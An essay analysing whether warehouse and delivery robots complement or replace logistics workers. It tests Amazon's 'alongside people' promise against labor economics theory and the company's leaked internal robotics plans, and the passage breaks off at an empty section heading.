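# Does Automation Complement Workers or Replace Them? The Evidence from Logistics

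## What companies promise, and five claims that can be tested

Since about 2012, the largest logistics firms have been filling their warehouses with robots, and some have begun to test driverless vehicles. They commonly say that the machines will work alongside people, not replace them. Del Rey (2025), in the Fortune article *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, recounts asking Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, on a London stage whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees today might have fewer as the robots spread. Brady answered that it "could have a thousand [employees] or more" and, when asked to confirm, said "Not less."

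Brady's explanation was that more robots let a building process more orders, which bring more unusual cases and errors that need a person. The robots also need people to repair and manage them, in jobs that pay better than the average warehouse role. Economists would say that such machines complement workers, meaning they raise demand for their labor. Machines that lower that demand substitute for workers. Either could be happening where people work alongside robots, since one person among ten robots may be doing what thirty people did before.

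Amazon has made this promise for years, with varying firmness. When it had a little over 500,000 employees, it wrote that "instead of taking away jobs, we're adding them in a big way". In October 2025 Brady told a reporter for the British political magazine The House, "It's an augmentation strategy." But Church reports in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* that Brady would not guarantee that no jobs would go, or that every worker could move into a new role. In June 2026 Amazon planned to spend more than €10 billion on its European fulfillment centers, much of it on robotics, and to add 25,000 jobs there. Four months later Mohammed Khan, a senior manager, could not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including Khan's own, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

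Amazon speaks as both an employer and a robot maker, because it builds most of its machines for itself. One market research firm put its share of American spending on warehouse automation in 2021 at 38%, according to *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch*, a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that argues for more robots. ITIF is more candid than the companies. It accepts that warehouse workers may lose jobs, though it adds that "much of this could be through attrition", and it asks the National Science Foundation to stop favoring projects designed to "complement rather than replace human workers".

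### The work, and which parts machines take

An online order usually passes through three kinds of building. The fulfillment center stores the goods and packs the order, a sort center groups parcels by region, and a delivery station prepares them for the driver. The work starts with receiving, when people unload trailers, check the goods and unpack the cartons. Stowing means putting each item into a free storage space and recording where it went. Picking, or fetching what a customer has ordered, takes more time than any other activity in the building. Packing comes next, then sorting by destination, then loading. The last mile is driving to the address and handing over the parcel. One center in Kent, Washington, which Supply Chain Dive toured, can handle more than a million items a day with about 3,500 workers.

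Conveyors, the simplest of the machines, carry goods between fixed points. At some European delivery stations, newer equipment tips parcels from carts onto the belt and scans them from six sides, work that people used to do by hand.

Amazon acquired goods-to-person robots when it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012. The robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and brings it to a worker at a workstation. The worker still finds the item, grasps it and puts it in a container, but no longer walks the aisles. Autonomous mobile robots are self-steering carts. Some follow a picker through the aisles and carry the load, and others move goods between workers. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) and other texts often put both types under one name, but they change a picker's job in different ways. Shelf-carrying robots keep the picker in one place, while the same text describes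 the accompanying kind as relieving pickers of the trip back to the depot. Amazon's self-steering cart, Proteus, moves loads of nearly 400 kilograms. In June 2026 it worked at 25 American sites and only around the loading docks, Davey reported for Reuters in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push*.

Robotic arms can grip closed parcels more easily than loose products, which come in many shapes and lie jumbled together. Amazon uses one arm, Robin, to move closed parcels from conveyors onto small robots and another, Cardinal, to stack them in carts. Driverless vehicles take over the driving, but a person or another machine still has to carry each parcel from the curb to the door.

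| Step | Machines that take over part of it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Conveyors; arms that unload trailers | Check goods, open cartons, put products into bins |
| Stowing | Goods-to-person robots bring the shelves; arms place some items | Place most items; check and feed items to the arms |
| Picking | Goods-to-person robots; mobile robots that carry the load; arms for some items | Find and grasp most items |
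| Packing | Machines that make a bag or box to size | Pack orders of several items |
| Sorting | Conveyors, scanners, arms | Deal with jams and damaged parcels; sort by route at many delivery stations |
| Loading | Mobile robots bring carts to the dock | Fill the truck; fill the delivery van |
| Driving | Driverless vehicles, on a few routes | Drive nearly all delivery vans |
| Handing over | Drones and sidewalk robots, in a few places | Carry the parcel to the door |

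The middle column is easy to overinterpret. Robots helped at some point with 75% of the items Amazon delivered in 2024, but, as BTW Media points out in an analysis of the fleet, that includes items on a shelf that a robot fetched and a person then picked, checked and packed. In a trial in early 2025, the picking version of Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, completed about 71.5% of the requests assigned to it, with manual stations as the fallback. Announced systems may also not stay in use. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*, Greenawalt (2025) presented a system of several arms as the future core of Amazon's same-day sites, but according to a note added in February 2026, Amazon no longer uses it. Even at Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, people still unpack the cartons, a task Weise calls "stubbornly manual"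 in *The Robots Fueling Amazon's Automation*.

The opposite mistake is to treat the workers who remain as proof that the machines complement them. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a stowing robot that Amazon tested in a working fulfillment center. One person checks the items and feeds three robot cells. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. If each cell keeps up that rate, the robots put away about 670 items for each hour that person works, nearly three times as many as a person stows by hand. The true gain is smaller because people must also repair the cells and deal with failures. Nearly 5% of 100,000 attempts ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor. Still, labor per unit, the hours of human work that each item needs, probably falls by a good deal, even though the robot cells need a person to feed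 them.

### Five claims inside one promise

"Robots will work alongside people" can be true even if much of what listeners infer from it is false. The statement can be taken to imply at least five separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest is the *job-retention claim*: that no current worker is dismissed because of automation. Amazon's executives come close to making it. Brady has said that "We will never run out of things to do for our employees", which Nusca (2025), in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, reads as a careful distinction between replacing tasks and replacing long-serving workers. Personnel records would confirm the claim if, a year or two after the machines arrive, everyone whose task has gone either has other work with the firm or has left by choice. A layoff that the firm attributes to automation would refute it, as would the closure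 of a manual site whose orders move to a robotic one. Some dismissals will be hard to classify. When shelf-carrying robots ended 10 to 20 miles of daily walking, Amazon expected its pickers to pick more items per hour, according to Del Rey (2024), in *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout*. If a firm dismisses someone for missing a target that the robots raised, automation arguably caused the dismissal, even though the firm will record a different reason.

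Brady's "not less" is an example of the *headcount claim*, that automation does not leave an employer with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. To test it, one would compare employers that automated with similar ones that did not, over the same years. The claim holds if the automating employers have at least as many jobs and fails if they have fewer, even if their own employment is growing. Amazon defends its record by citing the hundreds of thousands of people it has hired since it brought in robots, but online shopping grew throughout that period, so the hiring is weak evidence for the claim. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* adds that most of the hires are seasonal, so hours of work are a better measure than hires.

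The count should also cover the whole employer, because a building can keep its 1,000 workers by handling orders that would have gone to a second building, which then never opens. It matters who counts as a worker, because a promise to "employees" may not cover the people a driverless van would affect. Amazon has more than 275,000 drivers who work through its delivery partners, and in Europe it has over 400,000 contractors and seasonal staff, compared with 230,000 employees.

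The *job-quality claim* is that the work left to people is more varied, skilled and self-directed. Nicola Fyfe, who runs Amazon's European delivery operations, promised "more high-skilled work" when the company brought new machines into its delivery stations, Supply Chain Dive reported. Surveys or observation of the same jobs before and after the machines arrive could support the claim by showing that people do a wider range of tasks and decide more for themselves. The claim fails if most workers end up repeating one motion at a pace that software sets, even if a few technicians get more interesting work.

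Those technicians are the main evidence for the *pay-and-promotion claim*, that automation raises pay or opens better-paid jobs that existing workers can reach. 41NBC's *Inside Amazon's robot-powered future* describes Aaron Martin, who stocked bins in an Amazon warehouse at $11 an hour, trained through a company apprenticeship and now repairs robots for more than $40. His career shows that such a move is possible, but how many workers can make it depends on the number of technician posts per warehouse worker and how many go to people from the warehouse floor. Amazon says it has trained more than 700,000 workers for higher-paying jobs, a figure that ETCentric's *Amazon Deploys Millionth Factory Robot, Workforce Shrinks* repeats, but this doesn't show how many got those jobs. Higher wages than at similar sites without robots would support the claim, as would a substantial share of pickers and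 stowers moving up. Flat wages would refute it if the firm also filled its few good posts from outside. Church pointed out to Brady that if one robot replaces ten people, all ten cannot manage it. Brady replied that faster delivery and more stock would bring more demand, and that people could move into monitoring and supervision.

The last claim, the *safety claim*, is that automation reduces injuries. Amazon said that injuries at its robotic warehouses were 8.5% lower in 2023 than at its other sites, and *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, November 2026) cited a 43% drop in the company's recordable incident rate over six years. Neither figure is the right test, because the first compares buildings that may differ in much besides robots, and the second covers years in which other things at Amazon changed too. A better test would measure injuries per hour worked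 at the same sites before and after they got robots, and compare the change with that at similar sites that got none, with no change in how managers record injuries. If that comparison showed that rates stayed level or rose, the claim would be wrong, even where the robots had removed the heaviest lifting.

### How a workforce shrinks without dismissals

A firm's job-retention claim can hold in the same year that its headcount claim fails. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers, and each year about 400 quit and are replaced. It installs robots that cut labor per unit by a fifth, and orders stay level, so it needs only 800 people. The manager hires 200 replacements instead of 400 and dismisses nobody. Every worker who wanted to stay still has a job, but the warehouse employs 200 fewer people. Economists would find this loss only as avoided hiring, meaning jobs the firm would have filled without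 automation, and the people who would have taken those jobs never learn of it.

Warehouses are unusually well suited to this kind of shrinkage. Some teams at Amazon have warned that the company could run out of people to hire, in part because its warehouse workers quit or get fired so quickly. Turnover is also highest in the jobs that companies most want robots to do. Inbound Logistics' *Robots Take On Warehousing's Hardest Jobs* reports that trailer loading and the consolidation of totes, the plastic bins that carry goods around the building, have both the worst injury rates and the most departures. That is a decent argument for automating these jobs, but it also means that companies can cut them fastest without dismissing anyone. The dispute over Amazon's leaked plans is largely about the difference between dismissing workers and leaving jobs unfilled, because the plans concern future jobs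 that Amazon would not need to fill.

Growth makes the loss even harder to see. If orders in the same warehouse rise by 25%, it still needs 1,000 people with the robots, and Brady's "not less" comes true. Without the robots, the same orders would have needed 1,250 people, so there are 250 fewer jobs than there would have been. Brady would reply that the robots brought in the extra orders by making delivery faster and cheaper. If they brought in all of them, the warehouse would have stayed at 1,000 people without robots, and no jobs are missing. If they brought in half, it would have grown to 1,125, and the shortfall is 125. The payroll is 1,000 people in each case, so telling the cases apart requires an estimate of employment without the robots, usually based on similar warehouses that did not get them.

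## Economic theory: when automation raises or lowers the demand for workers

Any estimate of what employment would have been without robots depends on a theory of how machines affect jobs. Most economists who study the question now start from tasks, the separate activities that make up a job, such as a picker's walking and grasping. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out the standard version in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which distinguishes three effects of a new machine on the demand for labor.

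The *displacement effect* is the loss of work when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. The *productivity effect* raises the demand for workers. When a machine does a task more cheaply, the cost of the product falls, customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. For example, if cheaper picking brings in more orders, a warehouse needs more people to pack them. The *new-task effect*, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is the demand for workers to do tasks that did not exist before, such as repairing the robots or picking up the items they drop.

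An industry's wage bill equals its value added (the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys) multiplied by labor's share of that value. Displacement lowers labor's share, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises value added. If labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, value added must grow by 20% to restore the wage bill. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation alone always lowers labor's share and may lower the demand for labor even as it raises productivity. They attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), a weaker new-task effect, and slower productivity growth.

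A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. A robot that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces displaces as much work as a far cheaper robot, but it hardly lowers prices, so it creates little new demand.

Some recent evidence supports the new-task effect. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) trace new kinds of work to rises in demand at particular places and times, and find that such work creates new expertise that employers pay extra for. This is encouraging for the pay-and-promotion claim, but the theory doesn't imply that the new tasks will be in the same building as the lost ones, or with the same employer. Some of the work that warehouse robots create is in robot factories and software offices.

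### How much growth keeps hours constant

The same reasoning works in the units that warehouse managers use, hours and items:

hours of work = output × labor per unit

Suppose a warehouse needs 100 hours of work to handle 1,000 items. Robots remove 30 of those hours and add 5 hours of repair and monitoring, so the same items now take 75 hours. Labor per unit has fallen by 25%, with the technicians' time included. To go on providing 100 hours of work, the warehouse must handle 1,333 items, a third more than before. In general, if labor per unit falls by a share *s*, total hours stay the same only if output grows by

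break-even growth = *s* / (1 − *s*)

To keep employment constant, output must grow by a larger percentage than the cut in labor per unit. A 10% cut requires about 11% more output, a 50% cut requires twice the output, and a 75% cut requires four times the output. The arithmetic is the same for a conveyor belt and an AI agent, and it does not depend on why output grows.

For the headcount claim, though, the reason matters, because the robots themselves have to bring in the extra orders. One way they could do so is through lower prices. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If robots cut the cost of each unit by a share *c* and the firm passes all of it on to customers, sales rise by roughly the elasticity times *c*. Setting that equal to break-even growth gives the lowest elasticity at which no hours disappear:

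elasticity ≥ *s* / (*c* × (1 − *s*))

If automation cuts labor per unit by 25% and cost by 10%, and the price falls by the same 10%, each 1% off the price would have to bring in about 3.3% more orders to keep employment from falling. This assumes a linear demand curve. With constant elasticity, the figure is about 2.7%, which is still high.

Unit cost falls by a smaller percentage than labor per unit because wages are only part of the cost. Where wages make up 40% of unit cost, cutting hours per unit by a quarter saves 10%. If the robots cost the equivalent of 4% of the old unit cost, the saving shrinks to 6%, and the price elasticity of demand required to keep employment from falling rises to 5.6. If the firm also keeps half of the saving as profit, the required elasticity rises to 11.

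Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a much lower threshold of exactly 1. Labor is the only cost in the model and firms compete on price, so a 25% cut in labor per unit cuts the price by 25%. This simplification is reasonable for a whole industry over a long period. In American steel, output per hour rose more than a hundredfold between 1860 and 2011, and prices fell by a similar proportion. But the model overstates how much prices would fall when a single warehouse operator buys robots.

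It is also too generous because storing and packing a product, such as a phone charger, is a small part of the price shoppers pay. If that part is a tenth, a 10% saving in the warehouse takes 1% off the price of the charger, and shoppers would have to buy a third more chargers in response to that 1% discount. That is not plausible, so the argument that robots create their own demand can't rest on price alone. Brady, Amazon's robotics chief, also cited faster delivery and a wider range of goods, and Bessen agrees that technology can raise demand by improving speed or quality. Demand would still have to grow by the same amount, but most of the growth would have to come from better service.

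A growing market makes it much easier for a firm to appear to keep a promise that automation won't reduce headcount, because the lost jobs are ones it never fills. Orders that grow by 10% a year are up by a third after three years, so a firm that cuts labor per unit by a quarter over that time can keep all its hours of work even if the robots bring in no new customers. This growth isn't evidence that the robots preserved jobs, since orders would have grown without them.

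### Unmet demand, and demand taken from rivals

Demand responds more strongly to lower prices when more of it is still unmet. Bessen reports that in the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment more than tripled. Later, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and the number of production workers in cotton and synthetic fabric mills fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

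Bessen's explanation is that buyers have many uses for a product and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most, so a price cut opens up many others. Once the price is low, most uses are already worth paying for, and a further cut adds little demand. Bessen shows that for several common distributions of these values, elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. As an industry keeps getting more efficient, its employment therefore rises for decades and later falls. Employment in steel and cars followed the same course, although it peaked in cars nearly a century later than in textiles.

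The theory does not show where parcel delivery is on that curve. Same-day grocery delivery may be roughly where cloth was in 1850, with most potential customers still unwilling to pay the price. Two-day delivery of a phone charger, which many people already regard as free, may be closer to cloth in 1950.

Demand also responds more to price for a single firm than for its whole industry, because the firm can take customers from rivals. Earlier research summarized in *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) found that firms that adopt robots have expanded their overall employment, but possibly at the expense of competitors or of their own production workers. Suppose one delivery firm cuts labor per parcel by 25% and its price by 10%, and gains a third more parcels, just enough to keep its hours constant. Its rivals then buy the same robots and match the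 price, so the first firm loses its advantage. If the price elasticity of demand for the whole market is 1, total parcels rise by 10% and the industry needs 17.5% fewer hours than before automation.

### When the remaining task is the bottleneck

Even where automation leaves fewer workers, each may become more valuable. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that computers take over routine tasks while increasing people's advantage in solving problems and adapting. Economists often formalize this idea with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production takes many steps and a failure in any one ruins the result, so making some steps more reliable raises the value of doing the others well.

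Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. More time on a task improves its quality, and output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If a worker splits an eight-hour day equally among four tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Output then rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4, if the machine does its task as well as the worker did. If the machine does the task only 42% as well, output stays about the same. Because tasks affect one another, Gans and Goldfarb conclude, partial automation can raise workers' income, and indices that add up the tasks a machine could do will overstate job losses.

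The model fits lawyers better than warehouse pickers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can prepare a better case, while a picker who no longer walks picks more items but does not pick each one better. Each hour of the picker's work becomes more valuable, but the firm needs fewer hours to fill the same orders, so employment again depends on whether orders grow enough to offset the hours saved.

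A bottleneck task is also valuable only as long as no machine can do it. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla illustrate this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026) with a task that costs $10 million to automate. A firm that automates it still needs the worker if the job includes 19 other tasks, but saves the whole wage if it is the last task left. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate a job's last task, and they reach it sooner in jobs with fewer tasks. Imas and Shukla name trucking and warehousing as jobs that deserve more concern than they get. Amazon's picking robots fit the pattern. Once robots brought the shelves to the picker, little of the job remained except finding and grasping items, and Amazon has since built robotic arms that can grasp them.

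Pay is hard to predict once full automation becomes a credible threat. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that the worker's contribution may then be worth more than ever, but the employer also has a better alternative to the worker.

Full automation may be a long way off in many warehouses. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, because each further gain in a system's accuracy costs more than the one before and people can finish what the system leaves undone. The model describes AI systems, but warehouses face a similar choice with a robot arm that handles most products and fails on the awkward ones. If the comparison holds, warehouses will need people for decades, though possibly far fewer of them, since an arm that can reliably place 70% of the items takes over most of the work.

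Firms may also adopt automation in jumps. Because automating one task changes the return on automating the next, firms in Gans and Goldfarb's model can find it best to adopt several machines at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. A logistics firm might change little for years and then open a building designed around a full set of machines. Several years of stable employment are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that automation won't replace workers.

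### Which part of the job the machine takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over, so higher output per worker does not by itself raise pay. Most jobs combine expert tasks, which require training, with tasks that almost anyone can do, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that are not automated. When automation takes over the expert tasks, people without the training can do the job, so more of them enter it and pay falls. When it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

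Stock and inventory clerks, whose work overlaps with that of warehouse workers, lost expert tasks. Computers took over much of the checking, pricing and record-keeping and left the clerks with the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of these clerks in the United States rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks and kept the problem-solving. Over the same period, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

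Much else changed in shops, warehouses and offices over those 38 years, so two occupations prove little. For their main evidence, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise of each task by how rare and specialized the words in its description were. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay generally fell and employment rose relative to other occupations, while the reverse generally happened in those that lost simple tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

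Their theory assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1. If demand for parcels is less elastic than that, a logistics job could lose its expert tasks and pay less without gaining any workers.

The forecast for pickers is mixed. Walking takes no training, so automating it should not lower their pay. Learning a building's layout and planning routes through it does take some training, and robots that bring the shelves to pickers make that knowledge unnecessary too. The remaining work is close to what Autor and Thompson classify as generic, such as boxing lightweight items, which any adult can do with almost no training. All generic work pays the same in their model, so pickers' wages would follow those of other generic jobs nearby, however many items the robots help each picker handle.

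Firms could assign the new expert work, such as diagnosing a stuck robot, to pickers or to separate technicians. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies how firms redesign jobs after automation and finds that wage changes depend on the most expert task in the job. A picker who also learns to maintain the robots could therefore earn more, while one who calls a technician would not. Firms can choose either arrangement with the same robots, so whether the pay-and-promotion claim holds depends partly on how they design jobs.

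### The best case on each side

The best argument that automation need not replace workers starts with labor shortages. Suppose a warehouse needs 1,250 people to fill its orders and can hire only 1,000. A 20% cut in labor per unit lets those 1,000 people fill every order, which eliminates 250 vacancies but no filled jobs. Butollo (2024), in *The Rebound Effects of Automation*, expects shortages to shape the coming decades in rich countries and regards them as a major reason why firms automate. Butollo also argues that automation creates work, because firms use it to offer more products and more customized services, which makes the economy more complex, and because people have to install and run the systems. Employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew from 632 million to 679 million between 2013 and 2022, despite many warnings about robots. If demand for fast delivery is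 far from satisfied, cheaper and quicker warehouses could sell services that nobody could offer before, and total hours could rise even as labor per unit fell.

The OECD total covers every industry, so it cannot show what happened in warehouses. Butollo also looked at short case studies in logistics, manufacturing and care, and found the technology "barely equipped" to relieve the worker shortages that had motivated it. This weakens the claim that robots fill such shortages, although it also suggests that they displaced few people.

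A shortage also depends on the wage. An employer that dominates its local labor market may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so each hire costs it more than the advertised wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, note that this gives such an employer a reason to automate more than is efficient. It could also have vacancies that it wants to fill at the current wage but won't raise pay to fill. If workers were truly unavailable, pay should have been rising quickly before employers brought in robots.

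Automation can reduce the demand for warehouse workers even if the machines are not exceptional. Wages are part of a warehouse's costs, and those costs are part of what shoppers pay, so even a large saving of labor lowers prices only slightly. Much of an automating firm's growth comes at the expense of its rivals, who can copy it. Warehouse jobs also consist of few tasks, so each new machine takes over a large part of the work.

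Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2024 paper adds a reason to expect losses in pay as well. Firms gain most from automating jobs that pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. They also estimate that the inefficiency of targeting these jobs cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. Smaller gains generate less new demand, and so create less other work. Their argument implies that a well-paid unionized driver is more at risk from driverless vans than a low-paid driver.

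*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competing firms automate more than would be best for them jointly, because workers who lose their wages buy less and each firm bears only a fraction of the lost sales. For logistics alone, this effect must be small, because warehouse workers make up a small share of online shoppers. It would matter more if many industries automated at the same time.

Each side's argument implies something about quantities that researchers can measure:

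| Quantity | If the promise is right | If the promise is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that the robots themselves bring in | At least *s* / (1 − *s*) more | Fewer than that |
| Source of those orders | New demand across the whole market | Mostly customers of rival firms |
| Cost per parcel and price of delivery | Fall nearly as fast as labor per unit | Fall much more slowly |
| Vacancies and pay before the robots | Vacancies stay open although pay rises quickly | Vacancies stay open while pay hardly moves |
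| Hours of new work for each hour removed | Many, in jobs open to current workers | Few, or with other employers |
| Time needed to learn the remaining work | Longer than before | Shorter than before |

The top two rows matter most for the headcount claim, but they are the hardest to fill in because nobody can directly observe which orders came in because of the robots. Labor per unit is much easier to find, since every large operator tracks it, but outsiders usually have to estimate it by dividing a firm's employees by its parcels. That estimate can mislead because a firm that contracts out its deliveries will also seem to need fewer people per parcel.

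## Amazon's internal plans and staffing record

Amazon's managers estimate how many people the company would need without more robots. Some of these estimates became public in October 2025, after The New York Times obtained internal documents setting out the robotics team's plans to 2033. The team counted the hires Amazon would avoid by adding robots.

### What the leaked plans imply

The team expected that by 2027 Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 American workers it would otherwise need, and save about 30 cents on every item it packs and delivers. According to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, executives told the board in 2024 that robots could let Amazon keep its US workforce at roughly 1.2 million while sales doubled by 2033, avoiding more than 600,000 hires. The team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations. In its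 2025 strategy plan, which Futurism quotes, the team was confident it could "flatten Amazon's hiring curve over the next 10 years".

Keeping the workforce at 1.2 million doesn't require any dismissals, although some headlines, including Nusca's, described the plan as robots replacing half a million people. The plan is therefore compatible with the job-retention claim and even with Brady's "not less". It is much harder to reconcile with the headcount claim, because the team took the growth in sales as given and planned to use robots to serve it without adding people. If sales would have doubled anyway, Amazon will have over 600,000 fewer jobs than it would have had without the robots, and it will still be able to say truthfully that it employs as many Americans as before.

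At today's labor per unit, selling twice as much would take 2.4 million people, 1.2 million more than now. The team's estimate was only 600,000, so if it covers the whole US workforce, the team must have expected labor per unit to fall by a quarter even without the planned robots.

| If Amazon sells twice as much in 2033 | Labor per unit (today = 1) | US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit stays the same | 1 | 2.4 million |
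| Baseline without the planned robots | 0.75 | 1.8 million |
| Plan with the robots | 0.5 | 1.2 million |

On this reading, the planned robots have to cut labor per unit by a third, from the baseline of 1.8 million people to 1.2 million. Alternatively, the team may have excluded jobs that don't grow in proportion to orders, such as legal work. The remaining 600,000 or so jobs would then have doubled to 1.2 million, and the robots would have to cut labor per unit in half.

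Nothing outside Amazon confirms the baseline. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Aims to Replace 600,000 Future Hires With Robots* notes that the company had never announced plans to hire that many people. Still, the number isn't absurd given Amazon's past growth. Its US workforce has more than tripled since 2018, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reportedly plans to replace 500,000 jobs with robots*, so it grew by at least 800,000 in about seven years. Adding another 600,000 over eight years would be slower growth, but the earlier period included the pandemic boom in online shopping.

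It is unclear whether Amazon could have found these workers. According to *Amazon's warehouse problems* (Mellor, 2022), a leaked 2021 research memo warned that the company might run out of people to hire by 2024 if nothing changed. Had that happened, some of the 600,000 jobs would have stayed vacant with or without robots. But in 2025 Amazon planned to hire 250,000 seasonal workers for the third year running, Chain Store Age reported. Either the supply of workers was larger than forecast or Amazon changed how it hired.

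If automation cut labor per unit by 75% by 2033 while sales only doubled, Amazon's workforce would halve instead of staying level. The team must therefore have set the 75% goal for a later date or meant the share of operations in which a machine takes some part. By that looser definition, Amazon claimed that robots were already involved in 75% of its deliveries in 2024.

A saving of 30 cents is 1.5% of the price of a $20 item. A price cut of that size would have to raise orders by about 13% to bring back the 160,000 jobs, which is far more than any plausible response to price. The saving also seems small for so many jobs. Amazon expected to deliver 5.9 billion packages in 2023 (Morris, 2023, *Amazon is set to deliver 5.9 billion packages this year*). At two items per package, saving 30 cents per item comes to $3.5 billion a year, or about $22,000 for each avoided job. That is less than a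 full-time warehouse worker earns, so if these rough numbers are right, much of the wage savings goes toward paying for the robots.

Extra demand is more likely to come from faster shipping. Karen Weise, who reported the story for the New York Times, said in Alabama Public Radio's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025) that people buy more from Amazon when it ships faster. She also expected rivals to respond by investing in robots sooner, which would shrink Amazon's advantage.

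### Amazon's reply

Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokesperson, told Gizmodo that the documents "appear to reflect the perspective of just one team" and don't represent the company's overall hiring strategy. That caution is fair, because a robotics team competing for investment has an incentive to predict large savings, and other teams may plan to hire. But Weise said that some of the documents were presentations to Amazon's board, so those were more than one team's private speculation.

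Udit Madan, Amazon's head of worldwide operations, gave a better answer, saying that Amazon has a record of putting the savings from automation into new roles and citing its new delivery hubs in rural areas. This is the productivity effect, and outsiders can at least estimate its size here. Amazon has said that each new rural station creates about 170 jobs on site, besides work for drivers. It would take more than 900 stations to offset 160,000 avoided hires, and only stations that Amazon wouldn't have built without the savings should count.

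Nantel also mentioned the 250,000 seasonal jobs. That number was the same for three years, which is, if anything, what one would expect from a company whose hiring is leveling off.

The documents also show that Amazon considered avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in favor of "advanced technology" and "cobot", short for collaborative robot. It also considered improving its image through community events such as parades and toy drives. Amazon told the New York Times that it isn't asking employees to avoid certain terms and that its community work is unrelated to its automation plans.

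### Shreveport and its copies

The Shreveport warehouse, which opened in 2024 with about a thousand robots, is the only place where the documents describe something that had already happened. Amazon estimated that it employed roughly 25% fewer people there that year than it would have without automation. Weise, who visited, described large areas with almost nobody in them, alongside work still done by hand. The 25% figure is Amazon's own comparison with a hypothetical warehouse, but the company had the records to make it properly and little reason to improve its public image in an internal paper.

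The 2033 plan looks ambitious by this estimate. Robots would have to save between a third and a half of the labor across the network, so the average site would have to save a larger share of its labor than the showcase site did in its first year.

The number of robots in a building is a poor measure of how much labor they save, because a few dozen robotic arms may replace more work than a large fleet of shelf-carrying robots. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* describes a fulfillment center in Delaware with about 6,000 robots, six times as many as Shreveport.

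Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design in about 40 facilities by the end of 2027, beginning with one in Virginia Beach. Virginia's governor announced that site in 2023 with a promise of about 1,000 full-time jobs. If the Shreveport ratio applies, the same building without the robots would have needed about 1,330 people, a difference of about 330 jobs that the announcement did not mention.

Unlike a new warehouse, a retrofitted one already has workers. The documents projected that the warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, would need up to 1,200 fewer workers after its conversion, Futurism reported. Amazon could make that reduction through departures and transfers, so the job-retention claim might still hold, but the reduction would contradict Brady's "not less", which was about a single building.

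The 40 copies account for far fewer than the 160,000 avoided hires. Amazon's *Our Facilities* describes large fulfillment centers for small goods as employing more than 1,500 people. If each of the 40 has 1,500 workers and would have had 2,000 without the robots, together they avoid 20,000 jobs, an eighth of the 160,000. Even if each avoided 1,200 jobs, the Stone Mountain figure, they would avoid only 48,000. The rest must come from adding robots to other sites, from software, or from delivery stations, unless the 160,000 figure is too optimistic.

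### Fewer people per building, more parcels per person

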